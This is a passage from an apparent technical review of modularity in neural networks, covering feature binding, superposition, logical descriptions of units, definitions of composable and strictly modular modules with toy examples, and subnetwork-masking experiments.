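People make similar errors. According to Treisman's feature integration theory, attention selects one location at a time and combines the features there. Without this step, people can see illusory conjunctions, such as a blue circle and a red square when they are shown a red circle and a blue square. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that models which combine images with language process all parts of an image in parallel, without explicitly selecting a location, and may make the same errors.

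*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on tasks such as finding a green T among other coloured shapes. Most of the model's misplaced attention went to objects that shared a feature with the target. This is evidence for a factored code, which would produce such interference because a green X and a red T both partly match a green T.

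*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) found that models of this kind keep objects apart with a spatial index that doesn't depend on the objects' features, and traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism. So trained models have something like the toy solution, although an index that later layers can look up is more flexible than repeating a calculation at every position. Compressing a whole image into one summary loses a lot of the information about which features belong together. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* reports that the summary vector in the vision models it studied contains less than half of this information.

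### Binding by synchrony

Another proposal uses timing. Two units that respond to the same object would be active at the same moments, or in phase. If the units for red are most active at one moment and those for circles at another, a later unit that adds up activity moment by moment never gets a sum above 2. Neuroscientists proposed decades ago that timing explains binding in the brain, and the idea remains controversial.

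Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026), in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, applied the idea to whole modules. By modules they mean parts of a network with their own weights, each of which takes in information from certain regions of an image. They are not response-defined modules. Each module in their network, SyncNet, has a content state and a phase, which is a vector $z$ of length 1. Module $k$ receives

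$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j\neq k} m_j\, \langle z_j, z_k\rangle$$

where $m_j$ is the message from module $j$, $M$ is the number of other modules, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. A message arrives at full strength from a module with the same phase, has no effect if the phases are at right angles, and arrives with its sign reversed if they are opposite. The phases change over several steps, depending on the modules' contents.

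Willems and colleagues tested whether SyncNet could handle new combinations of familiar objects. Each question named two of 36 objects and asked about their spatial relation, such as whether one was above the other. In the hardest version, training paired each first object with only one second object. SyncNet answered 72.9% of questions about new pairs correctly, 5.1 percentage points more than the next best model. Guessing would give 50%. On a different test, with questions about three objects, SyncNet scored 78.9%, compared with 87.6% for the best alternative.

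The trained network depended on its changing phases, and fixing them after the initial assignment reduced its accuracy on new pairs to chance. But synchrony was not necessary for learning the task. A version trained from scratch to exchange messages between modules based on their contents scored 72.5%, though it also replaced the shared channel with direct attention between modules. A more controlled version kept the channel and scored 70.2%. Willems and colleagues consider the differences within the noise of five training runs, and conclude that the benefit probably came from dividing the work between modules. The tests measured how well the network recombined objects, not how often it made illusory conjunctions, so they are only indirect evidence about binding.

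### Windows above wheels

The best-known example of a conjunction in a trained network is a car detector in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied the network by interpreting its units and then reading the weights between them. The car detector, a unit in a middle-to-late layer, combines features for windows, car bodies and wheels from the previous layer. It responds most strongly to windows near the top of its area and wheels near the bottom. Its weights therefore specify how the parts are arranged as well as which parts are needed, and an image with wheels above windows would match them poorly.

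The car detector does not necessarily compute a strict "and". Depending on its weights and bias, a ReLU unit with graded inputs can respond to very strong evidence of windows even without wheels. Olah and colleagues based their account of the car detector on interpreting features and weights. They had stronger evidence for their account of curve detectors, because they used it to set those units' weights by hand and the results behaved much like the originals.

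InceptionV1 learned a version of "or". It has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right. The two pathways inhibit each other over several layers, and later units respond to heads facing either way. A cruder network could have ignored direction and responded to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

The network has a unit that detects cars, but the next layer spreads this feature over several units that mainly detect other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. Later layers can recover both features as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Measuring responses only in the layer with the mixed units would reveal units that respond to both dogs and cars, even though the previous layer had a clean car detector. A module defined by its responses can therefore exist in one layer and have no matching group of units in the next.

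The small models of Elhage and colleagues later learned the same kind of sharing, but this sharing may not explain every unit that responds to unrelated stimuli. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists other possible causes, such as rotated features and redundancy from noise in training, and reports that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model.

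### Describing units with logic

Also in 2020, researchers tried to find logical combinations automatically instead of studying one unit at a time. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for formulas such as "(water or river) and not blue" that match what activates a unit. They studied 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise places, using images with labels for every pixel. For each unit, they marked the pixels with the top 0.5% of activations, then measured how well these matched the pixels that satisfy a formula:

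$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both sets}}{\text{pixels in at least one set}}$$

IoU (intersection over union) is 1 for a perfect match. The search started from single labels and repeatedly extended the best formulas with "and", "or" and "not". For one unit, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-label formula that covered tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds but excluded football fields had an IoU of 0.17.

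Allowing up to ten labels raised the average IoU across all the units from 0.059 to 0.099, a 68% improvement but still a poor match. If the two sets of pixels were equal in size, an IoU of 0.099 would mean they shared only 18% of their pixels. Some improvement was inevitable, because a search that allows longer formulas can still keep a shorter one when it fits better.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% responded to at least some unrelated things, such as operating rooms, castles and bathrooms. Only 10 of the 88 meaningful units had formulas of the form "this and not that". Most of the rest had formulas that listed concepts joined by "or", often because the labels lacked a word for what the unit detected. For example, one unit's formula was "cradle or bus or fire escape", all of which have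 vertical rails. The study is therefore better evidence that units group related things than that they detect conjunctions such as "red and round".

A formula also describes only a unit's responses, not how the network computes them. A unit that matches "water and not blue" might have separate inputs for water and blue, or it might respond directly to muddy brown textures. A 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, gives another reason for caution. It found that the inputs that most strongly activate random directions show coherent patterns about as often as those that most strongly activate trained units.

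### Whole digits instead of parts

A network can recognise an object without combining its parts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes using dictionary learning to look for features in small fully connected networks (one to three layers of 16 to 64 units) trained on handwritten digits. Dictionary learning looks for a set of directions such that each list of activations is approximately the sum of a few of them. The directions it found looked like templates for whole digits, with several for different ways of drawing the same digit. The researchers had thought they might find parts of digits, such as edges, lines and loops, as in the early layers of convolutional networks.

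Templates are consistent with Olah's argument about superposition. An image contains only one digit, so at most a few templates apply to it, and many templates can share a small layer with little interference. A code for parts would need several features to be active together, so sharing a layer would cause more interference.

The researchers doubted that the templates were the network's real features, because they could just be clusters of similar images. To reconstruct the activations accurately, the method needed either about as many features as there were images or many active features for each image. Adding more features also never stopped helping, so there was no plateau that might have indicated the right number. The best evidence that the templates were real features was that they had suitable effects on the output. For example, a direction for 0 raised the network's score for 0.

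This was an informal note about work that the team had already set aside in favour of language models. Dictionary learning has since become a standard way to look for features, but the doubt remains. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders, a common form of it, score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests when their directions hardly move from random starting points. The MNIST result is therefore a useful counterexample to the assumption that networks always build objects from parts, but it does not prove that these networks used templates.

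### Many conjunctions from few units

A network that computes the conjunction of every pair among 100 features would need 4,950 units if each conjunction had its own unit. Hänni and colleagues showed that each unit can instead help compute many conjunctions if few features are present at once. They connect each unit to a random subset of the features and subtract 1 from its input, so it is active when at least two features in its subset are present. To detect "red and round", a later layer averages the units connected to both features.

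Suppose there are 1,000 such units, and each has a 10% chance of being connected to any given feature. About ten units will be connected to both red and round. If only those two features are present, all ten units output 1, so their average is 1. If red is present without round but with $k$ other features, each of the ten units outputs 1 for every other feature in its subset, and the average is about $0.1k$. With two other features, the average is about 0.2, which is easy to distinguish from 1. With ten, it is also about 1, so it can no longer be used to distinguish an input that is red and round from one that just has many features.

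In their mathematical result, the number of units needed for a given accuracy grows more slowly than any power of the total number of features, provided the number of features present stays fixed. The construction may still be large in practice because, as Shi and colleagues point out, its bound includes the eighth power of a logarithm, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

It also doesn't show that training would find this solution. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a hidden layer of 1,000 units, followed by a weighted sum for each pair, to compute every pairwise conjunction of 100 features, with three present at a time. The trained units had connections to all the features, not to a small subset. Each unit's weights took one of two values, roughly 0.1 for about three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the others, with no visible pattern in which feature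 got which. For any pair of features, this produces four types of unit:

| Red | Round | A: both weights positive | B: red positive, round negative | C: red negative, round positive | D: both weights negative | 4(A − B − C + D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

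These values include a bias of 0.05 but not the noise from the other features. Averaging over many units of each type reduces this noise. When ten or more features were present at a time, training began to produce worse solutions, such as 0.4 times the sum of the two features, which isn't a conjunction.

Every unit in this network contributes to every conjunction. Newgas found the same arrangement even when there were enough units for each pair to have its own. The network can compute "red and round", but no separate group of units does this, so a search for modules defined by their responses would not find one for that conjunction.

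A conjunction can be readable from a layer even if the network doesn't use it. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes every pairwise conjunction readable with a weighted sum, provided that few features are present at once. A classifier trained to read "red and round" from a layer might therefore succeed even if computing that conjunction had never helped the network during training and no later unit depended on it.

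## Composable modules and strictly modular ones

In the toy network, a later unit detects red circles by combining the colour pair with the circle pair. This shows that the colour pair distinguishes red from blue while the rest of the network runs as usual, but not that it could still do so if the rest of the network changed or were removed.

### Two definitions

Neither "composable" nor "strictly modular" has an established definition for groups of hidden units, so the wording of both definitions here is new.

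A module is composable if a fixed later readout can combine its output with the outputs of other modules to compute something new, while the rest of the network is in its usual state. The readout is whatever uses the outputs, such as the unit that adds up four activations and subtracts 3. It has to be fixed because a readout that researchers retrain for every test could do part of the module's computation. Composability also depends on the task. The colour and circle pairs combine well for pictures of one object but not for crowded scenes.

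A module is strictly modular if its response to its own inputs stays the same when its context changes. The context is every activation outside the module other than its declared inputs. If $m(x, c)$ is the module's output for inputs $x$ and context $c$, strict modularity requires

$$m(x, c) = m(x, c')$$

for all the inputs that the module normally receives and all contexts $c$ and $c'$ in a stated range. The range could include only contexts that other stimuli normally produce, or it could include a context of all zeros, which is what remains after zero-ablating the rest of the network. Trained networks will rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so in practice one would report the largest difference and compare it with the error that the readout can tolerate.

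Similar words have other meanings in published work. For example, *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2023) uses "compositionality" for a feature of an architecture or dataset whose designers built it from components that can combine. An architecture can have this feature whether or not its components combine successfully after training.

Whether the rest of the network works without the module is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) calls a system functionally dissociable if damage to it has little or no effect on other systems. A dissociable module may still depend on those systems. Conversely, a unit that measures brightness directly from the image needs no other units to do so, but many other units may fail without it.

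### A red unit that depends on its context

Suppose that units 1 and 2 of the toy network each compute

$$\max(0,\ 2r - g)$$

where $r$ is a colour signal that equals 1 for red pictures and 0.5 for blue ones, and $g$ is the activation of an earlier unit that other parts of the network also use. For now, $g$ is always 1. The colour units then output 1 for red and 0 for blue, exactly as before. The circle units don't use $g$.

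| Stimulus | Each colour unit, $g=1$ | Conjunction unit, $g=1$ | Each colour unit, $g=0$ | Conjunction unit, $g=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Red square | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If we zero-ablate the shared unit, the conjunction unit gives false positives for red squares and blue circles. The colour pair is composable, but it isn't strictly modular over a range of contexts that includes $g=0$.

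Mean ablation repairs this failure by setting $g$ to 1, which restores every output. Subtracting 5 instead of 3 in the conjunction unit would also work, because the colour units still give different outputs for red and blue. The shared unit never varies, so it gives the colour units no information about the picture, and a bias of −1 could replace it.

The dependence is more serious if the shared unit carries information. Suppose that half of the pictures of each colour are bright, and that brightness adds 0.5 to $r$ and raises $g$ from 1 to 2. The two changes cancel in $2r - g$, so the colour units still output 1 for red and 0 for blue. But the mean of $g$ is now 1.5, and if $g$ is fixed at that value, a dim red picture and a bright blue one both give an output of 0.5.

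| Picture | $r$ | $g$ | Normal output | Output with $g$ fixed at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dim blue | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bright red | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Bright blue | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

A dim red circle and a bright blue circle now produce the same activations in all four units, so no readout could tell them apart. A different constant wouldn't help, because $r$ is 1 for both pictures. When $r=1$, the colour units need $g$ to distinguish a red surface in dim light from a blue one in bright light. Resample ablation gives them the wrong $g$ half the time, and they then encode dim red as blue or bright blue as red. Overall, their output is wrong for a quarter of pictures.

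The usual tests would not detect this. The normal responses of the four hidden units are the same as in the original toy network, so their layer's modularity score is still 0.5. The network also passes a double dissociation test, because ablating the colour pair destroys only colour information and ablating the circle pair destroys only shape information.

### Why combining well doesn't imply independence

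The example supports a general argument:

1. Researchers identify a response-defined module by running the whole network, so they measure each response in the context that the stimulus normally produces.
2. When a later unit combines modules successfully, it also receives outputs from those normal contexts.
3. Strict modularity requires the same output when the module's inputs occur with other contexts.
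4. Two modules can have identical outputs in all normal contexts and different outputs in others.

A shared response and successful combination therefore don't guarantee strict modularity, even together. The first three premises just apply the definitions, so only the fourth needs support, and a single example is enough. While $g$ stays at 1, a unit that computes $\max(0, 2r-g)$ and a unit that computes $\max(0, 2r-1)$ respond identically and are equally useful to later units, but only the first unit's response depends on $g$.

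Researchers can sometimes detect the dependence without an intervention. If two ordinary stimuli give a module the same inputs but it responds differently, something else must be influencing it. Dim red and bright blue are such a pair, because both give $r=1$. But this test requires knowing and measuring the module's inputs, whereas most of the grouping methods described earlier measure only its own activations.

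The argument establishes only that dependence is possible, and says nothing about how common it is in trained networks. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, give a reason to expect it. They trained networks with four inputs and four outputs, where each output should depend on only one input. A network can get the first output right by computing

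$$y_1 = f_1(x_1) + e(x_2, x_3, x_4)$$

where $f_1$ is the correct function and $e$ is a combination of irrelevant signals that cancel to 0. Ordinary training has little reason to remove $e$, because it causes no errors. If noise disturbs the hidden units, however, the signals no longer cancel exactly, and the irrelevant inputs begin to affect the output. The colour units have the same weakness, since they are right about bright pictures only while two effects of brightness cancel.

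To discourage such solutions, Qian and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

$$\sum w^2 h^2$$

Here $h$ is a unit's activation, $w$ is the weight on one of its outgoing connections, and the sum covers all hidden units and their outgoing connections. With enough training data, the penalty produced four separate pathways. When Qian and colleagues added noise in proportion to each activation, these networks made smaller errors than networks trained with an ordinary L2 penalty. This is evidence of hidden dependence in the L2 networks, but it is indirect because the noise also disturbed the signals that each output needed. A more direct test would change only the irrelevant pathways.

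The amount of training data needed to produce the separate pathways grew exponentially with the number of functions. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, a network needs examples that vary each input while the others stay nearly constant, and covering a high-dimensional space that densely takes a huge number of examples. So even a penalty that favours independent modules may not produce them with many functions and limited data.

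### What counts as an input

One objection to strict modularity is that every module would fail the test, because no part of a network can run without inputs. For example, if we ablate everything except units 1 and 2, they can't respond to red because they no longer receive a colour signal.

The definition avoids this problem by leaving the module's declared inputs in place. But if everything the module uses could be declared an input, no module would ever fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about Fodor's definition of a mental module. Information that a system draws on while operating doesn't count as an input, since otherwise every system would pass. Fodor's example is a parser, the mental system that works out the structure of a spoken sentence. It may use only the sounds that the senses deliver and the grammar stored inside it.

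With the shared unit, the colour pair is strictly modular if its declared inputs are $r$ and $g$, but not if $r$ is the only one. In both cases, anyone using the pair elsewhere can't supply only $r$. Declaring the inputs before the test therefore matters more than which of the two descriptions one prefers.

Another option is to redraw the module's boundary to include the shared unit. If that unit computes $g$ directly from the image, the larger module is strictly modular with the image as its input. But other parts of the network also use the shared unit, so changing it would affect them too. Repeatedly adding whatever the module depends on could also expand it to the whole network, which is trivially strictly modular because it has no context left. Passing the test is more informative for a small module with few inputs.

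Philosophers of psychology have also argued about redrawing a module's boundary in cases where one sense affects another. In the McGurk effect, people who hear a recording of "ba" while watching a video of somebody saying "ga" report hearing "da". The auditory system seems to be using outside information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, speech perception could still be a module if it is a single system that takes in both sound and vision. This defence is less plausible for the double flash illusion, in which people see one flash as two because they hear two beeps, since there is no obvious specialised system that would take in both the flash and the beeps. Redrawing a boundary is reasonable when the larger system has a recognisable function of its own, but not when it is done only to make the system count as a module.

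### Fodor's encapsulated modules

Fodor listed nine features of mental modules, including speed, a narrow subject matter and fixed neural circuitry. A module must have most of these features, and informational encapsulation is more or less essential. A system is encapsulated to the extent that it can't access information stored elsewhere while it processes its inputs. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. The illusion persists after people measure the lines, so their knowledge of the lengths doesn't seem to reach the part of the visual system that compares them.

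Encapsulation restricts the flow of information into a system. Fodor treated restrictions on the flow of information out of a system as a separate feature, inaccessibility. Strict modularity resembles encapsulation but doesn't require inaccessibility, because other units may read any activation inside the module as long as they don't change how it works.

It is also stricter than encapsulation in one respect. When $g$ is always 1, it gives the colour pair no information, so it arguably doesn't violate encapsulation, but the pair still stops working properly at $g=0$.

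The closest match to strict modularity in Fodor's work is his remark that science succeeds by finding subsystems "which behave, in isolation, in something like the way that they behave in situ". He thought that modules meet this condition and that the systems behind reasoning and belief don't, because almost anything a person knows can be relevant to what they should believe. Hidden units that are called a module because they respond alike may not behave the same way in isolation, so whether they meet the condition needs to be tested.

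Peter Carruthers, a philosopher who thinks that the whole mind is modular, uses a weaker kind of encapsulation than Fodor does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Fodor's kind narrow-scope, meaning that a system can't use any outside information, and Carruthers's kind wide-scope, meaning that there is some outside information it can't use. The colour pair with varying brightness is encapsulated only in the wide sense, because it uses $g$ but ignores everything else outside it, including the activations of the circle pair. Almost any hidden unit in a large network could qualify as encapsulated in the wide sense, so we can't use it to predict whether a module will work elsewhere.

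*Modules Reconsidered* (Zerilli, 2021) treats dissociability as essential to modularity and argues that the only likely modules in the brain are something like cortical columns, which are small vertical groups of neurons. Even these may not qualify, because strict modularity requires a region to keep stable relations between its inputs and outputs, and the surrounding network may prevent this.

A region that takes part in many tasks doesn't necessarily have this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a brain area once thought to be dedicated to faces that is also active for cars and birds. This suggests that the area has more than one use, but it could still respond to its inputs in the same way every time while different systems use the result. In the toy network, one later unit could use the colour pair to find red circles and another could use it to find red squares,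 without changing how the pair responds.

### Weak interactions and separate changes

The economist Herbert Simon proposed near-decomposability in the early 1960s as a description of complex systems. A system is nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them. Simon's example is a building with good insulation between rooms and poor insulation between the cubicles inside each room. The temperature evens out within each room in hours but takes days to even out across the building. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and the other rooms affect it in the long run only through something like their average temperatures.

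The colour pair fits part of this description, because its context affects it only through the single number $g$. However, that effect isn't weak, since raising $g$ from 1 to 2 changes the response to dim red from 1 to 0. Near-decomposability also distinguishes the short run from the long run, and an ordinary feedforward network has no separate short run because it computes each layer only once per input. The idea applies more naturally to recurrent networks, such as Béna and Goodman's, whose halves lost their specialisation as they exchanged signals.

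Another approach defines modules by whether each can be changed without changing the other. In *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, Sternberg (2001) calls two parts of a mental process modules if and only if they are separately modifiable in this way. To show this, an experimenter looks for selective influence, where one factor affects part A but not part B, and another affects B but not A. B's factor must also leave A unchanged at every level of A's factor, and vice versa. For example, if colour affects A and shape affects B, changing the shape must leave A unchanged for both red and blue pictures.

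The toy network with a shared unit passes this test. Changing the colour of a picture affects only the colour pair, and changing the shape affects only the circle pair, in both dim and bright pictures. Selective influence therefore doesn't require either part to work alone. It shows that each part is unaffected by the other's factor, although one may depend on a third part that the experimenter never disturbed. Even damage to the shared unit would count as a selective influence on the colour pair, because it wouldn't affect the circle pair.

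Sternberg also distinguishes pure measures, which reflect one part, from composite measures, which reflect several. Interpreting a composite measure requires a rule for how the parts' contributions combine. The output of the conjunction unit is a composite measure. Changing blue to red raises the output by 1 for circles but leaves it unchanged for squares. Under an additive rule, this difference implies that the two parts interact. However, the outputs fit a multiplicative rule perfectly, with colour and shape each contributing a factor of 1 or 0. The same data can therefore count for or against separate modules, depending on the rule.

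Sternberg describes Fodor's concept of a module as narrower than separate modifiability. Carruthers uses separate modifiability in an evolutionary argument that complex organisms need components natural selection can change one at a time. Critics reply that some traits can't change alone. The number of lungs, for instance, depends on the same genetic and developmental mechanisms as the body's left-right symmetry. Similarly, in training, adjusting the weights of units 1 and 2 changes only the colour pair, but adjusting the weights of the shared unit changes everything that relies on it.

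### Measuring communication

One proposal defines modules by how little information they exchange, so the modules of a perfectly modular system don't communicate at all. But a network made up entirely of such modules could never detect a red circle, because no unit would receive both colour and shape. A module is strictly modular if nothing outside it can affect it except through its declared inputs. Strict modularity is easier to combine with composition because it restricts only what affects a module, not where its outputs go.

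Measuring communication is also harder than it sounds. The standard measure of shared information between two activations, $B$ and $C$, is mutual information:

$$I(B;C) = \sum_{b,c} p(b,c)\log_2\frac{p(b,c)}{p(b)\,p(c)}$$

where $p(b,c)$ is how often the values $b$ and $c$ occur together. It is 0 if neither activation gives any information about the other.

Two units can have high mutual information without communicating. In the earlier set of ten pictures, where most of the red ones are circles, a colour unit and a circle unit share 0.28 bits. The two units are not connected in the original toy network, so their mutual information comes entirely from the pictures.

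It can also be 0 when one unit depends heavily on another. If brightness is independent of colour, the colour units' output gives no information about $g$, because the effects of brightness cancel out. An analysis of normal activations would miss the connection that the colour units rely on.

We can fix this by intervening on $g$, setting it to 1 or 2 at random regardless of the picture. When $g$ is 1, each colour unit outputs 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. When $g$ is 2, it outputs 0 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4. The mutual information between $g$ and the output is now 0.25 bits, so the intervention reveals the dependence.

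The result still depends on which values of $g$ one chooses. If brightness never varied, $g$ drawn from its normal values would always be 1 and the measure would be 0, although setting $g$ to 0 would disrupt the colour pair. An information-based definition therefore also has to specify a range of contexts.

### The four combinations

The two properties can occur in any combination. In each of these cases, the task is to detect red circles.

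| | Strictly modular | Not strictly modular |
|---|---|---|
| Composable | A colour pair that depends only on its red input | A colour pair that relies on a shared unit to correct for brightness |
| Not composable | A colour pair that responds to red anywhere in a scene with several objects | A colour pair that relies on a shared unit whose output stays at 1 when the brightness changes |

The bottom left case is the binding problem from the previous section. In the bottom right case, a bright blue picture gives $r=1$ and $g=1$, so the colour units respond as if it were red. The conjunction unit then responds to bright blue circles as if they were red ones. The colour units' responses would also change if $g$ changed.

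### Separate modules that don't combine

A module can also combine well with one partner and badly with another. Suppose that a colour module outputs 1.5 for red and 0.5 for blue, a shape module outputs 0.5 for circles and −0.5 for squares, and a later unit computes

$$\max(0,\ \text{colour} + \text{shape} - 1)$$

This gives 1 for a red circle and 0 for everything else, because the colour outputs are 0.5 too high and the shape outputs are 0.5 too low. If we replace the shape module with one that outputs 1 for circles and 0 for squares, the later unit also responds to red squares and blue circles, with an output of 0.5 for each. This can happen even if all three modules depend only on their own inputs, because the original two learned to compensate for each other.

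Jarvis and colleagues cite problems of this kind in several earlier architectures. Neural module networks, for example, assemble a different network for each question from a set of trained modules. A 2019 study found that these modules became coupled and didn't specialise usefully unless training included strong regularisation. In two other architectures, modules worked consistently only with the modules they were trained with. Designers had built the modules in all these architectures to be combined, but training made them less interchangeable.

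Jarvis and colleagues then investigated why modules fail to specialise. In their simplest example, eight objects differ in size, shape and colour, with two possible values for each. Each object also has features unique to it. A network must produce outputs that depend on the shared features, such as size, and outputs that are unique to each object. A network that learned the shared part separately could generalise from few objects. Three randomly chosen objects determine the shared part 57% of the time, and four do so 91% of the time. The network can learn the unique part only by seeing all eight objects.

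The networks in the theoretical analysis are linear, so what they learn can be calculated exactly. A single network with one shared hidden layer always mixes the two parts. If each object has three unique features, all as strong as the shared ones, the equations imply that a network trained on all eight objects gives the correct output for their size, but gets only 8/11 of that output from the shared features and the other 3/11 from features that identify individual objects.

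Separate hidden layers for the two kinds of output didn't solve the problem, because the module for shared outputs still received the unique features. It specialised fully only when it received only the shared features. Jarvis and colleagues illustrate the problem with a module meant to detect red. If many red things in its training images are Ferraris, it may learn to detect the Ferrari logo instead, and then fail when another part of the network uses it to find a red ball.

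A test with convolutional networks gave similar results. Each image showed three handwritten digits side by side, forming a number from 0 to 999. The network had to identify each digit and also choose the correct number from 1,000 separate labels. Jarvis and colleagues compared a network that used the same layers for both tasks with one that had two parallel sets of layers, each with half as many filters. Only the divided network's digit outputs had errors near 0 on both training and test images. Dividing the layers was enough to achieve this, even though both sets received the whole image. This is good evidence that sharing layers can interfere with learning the digits. But the main failure in this study is a failure to specialise, and the study doesn't show that modules fail to combine once they have specialised.

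Qian and colleagues state the stronger claim directly. They write that neural networks usually don't learn to compose independent factors even when they receive those factors as separate inputs. They base this on three earlier papers, and their own experiments are more encouraging about modules that designers build in. The task was to learn a function of the form

$$\chi\big(\psi_1(x_1) + \psi_2(x_2)\big)$$

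where $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ each depend on one input, and $\chi$ depends on their sum. In one experiment, the target was a bell-shaped surface. The training data contained only points where $x_1$ and $x_2$ had the same sign, and the test used points where they had opposite signs. A network with a separate module for each input typically did almost as well on the new points as on the training points. Two networks that mixed the inputs in their first hidden layer did much worse.

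The modules in this experiment had separate inputs, so neither could affect the other's response. But in about two or three of 20 runs, the modular network still learned a solution that was correct for the training data and wrong for new combinations of inputs. In a simple version of this solution, each module outputs the square of its input with the input's original sign, and the later layers ignore the sign of the total. If both inputs are 0.5, each module outputs 0.25, the total is 0.5, and the network correctly outputs 0.37. If the inputs are 0.5 and −0.5, the modules' outputs cancel, and the network outputs 1 instead of 0.37. The error comes from the readout, since each module responds to its own input exactly as it did during training.

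## Experiments that test modules alone and in combination

Testing whether a module is strictly modular requires changing or removing its context and seeing whether it still works. Testing whether it is composable requires checking that later layers get the right answer from several modules together. The most common experiment, ablating the module itself, shows only whether the network needs it. Four studies of trained networks provide the most evidence on whether modules are necessary and the least on whether they can be combined.

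### Searching for a subnetwork

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for the part of a trained network that performs one sub-task. They searched for individual weights instead of hidden units, because two functions can share a unit but use different weights, in which case the unit does little more than pass signals along.

The search leaves the weights as they are and learns which ones to delete. Each weight $w_i$ has a number $l_i$, and the search samples

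$$s_i = \sigma\Big(\frac{l_i - \log(\log U_1/\log U_2)}{\tau}\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ squashes its input into the range from 0 to 1, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ controls how close $s_i$ usually is to 0 or 1. The mask value $b_i$ is 1 if $s_i$ is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise, so the weight survives with probability $\sigma(l_i)$. The search then adjusts the $l_i$ to minimise

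$$\mathcal{L}_{sub}(b \odot w) + \alpha\sum_i l_i$$

The first term is the error on the sub-task with only the surviving weights. The second term lowers every $l_i$, so a weight tends to survive only if the sub-task needs it. The search can only keep or delete each weight, because mask values between 0 and 1 would let it rescale weights and possibly change the network's function.

The clearest result comes from networks that received four two-digit numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and had to output the last two digits of $a+b$ and of $c+d$. For each sum, Csordás and colleagues found a mask that selected a set of weights, then tested the network with only those weights and with only the others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

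| Weights kept | Feedforward, first sum | Feedforward, second sum | Recurrent, first sum | Recurrent, second sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those for the first sum | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All except those for the first sum | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Only those for the second sum | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All except those for the second sum | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

Guessing would be right 1% of the time. Each set of weights is therefore enough to compute its own sum, and removing it barely affects the other sum. This is strong evidence that the two parts work independently, but the task makes independence easy because the two sums have separate inputs and outputs.

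The feedforward networks still got about 20% of answers right after losing the weights for a sum, possibly because of redundancy. The search rewards the smallest set of weights that works, so if a network contains two copies of a function, the mask can select only one, and the other stays in the network when the selected weights are removed.

Csordás and colleagues were more interested in the low overlap between the masks. The networks learned addition separately for each sum instead of using one adder for both. When networks had to add or multiply the same two numbers, depending on an extra input, the masks for the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the hidden layers. Overall, the amount of sharing depended more on whether two functions had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they performed the same operation.

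### "Inside" and "in contact"

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, used a similar method on conjunctions, which makes their study the closest real counterpart to "red and round". A network receives four images, each containing two shapes, and has to pick the odd one out. In three of the images, one shape is inside the other and touches it. In the fourth, at least one of these conditions fails.

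The network could learn "inside" and "in contact" separately and combine them, or it could compare each image with a stored prototype of the whole arrangement. To tell these apart, Lepori and colleagues searched for the smallest subnetwork that detects "inside" whether or not the shapes touch. They then tested it on two sets of problems. In one set, the odd image differs from the others only in "inside", and in the other set, only in "in contact". If the network has a separate part for "inside", accuracy should follow this pattern:

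| Weights kept | Odd image differs in "inside" | Odd image differs in "in contact" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the "inside" subnetwork | High | Low |
| All except the "inside" subnetwork | Low | High |

If the network only has a prototype, each row should show no difference between the two columns.

The experiments covered three pairs of visual conditions, with the number of shapes as the third condition, and two kinds of grammatical agreement, such as a singular subject with a singular verb. Two types of convolutional network and a small language model, BERT-Small, learned these tasks almost perfectly in nearly every run. A vision transformer never learned them well enough to test.

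The expected pattern appeared in every type of network that passed this stage, but its strength varied. In ResNet50 networks trained on number and contact, for example, "in contact" behaved like a separate part, while "number" seemed more spread out. Pretraining BERT-Small on general text made the separation more consistent, but pretraining the vision networks made no clear difference.

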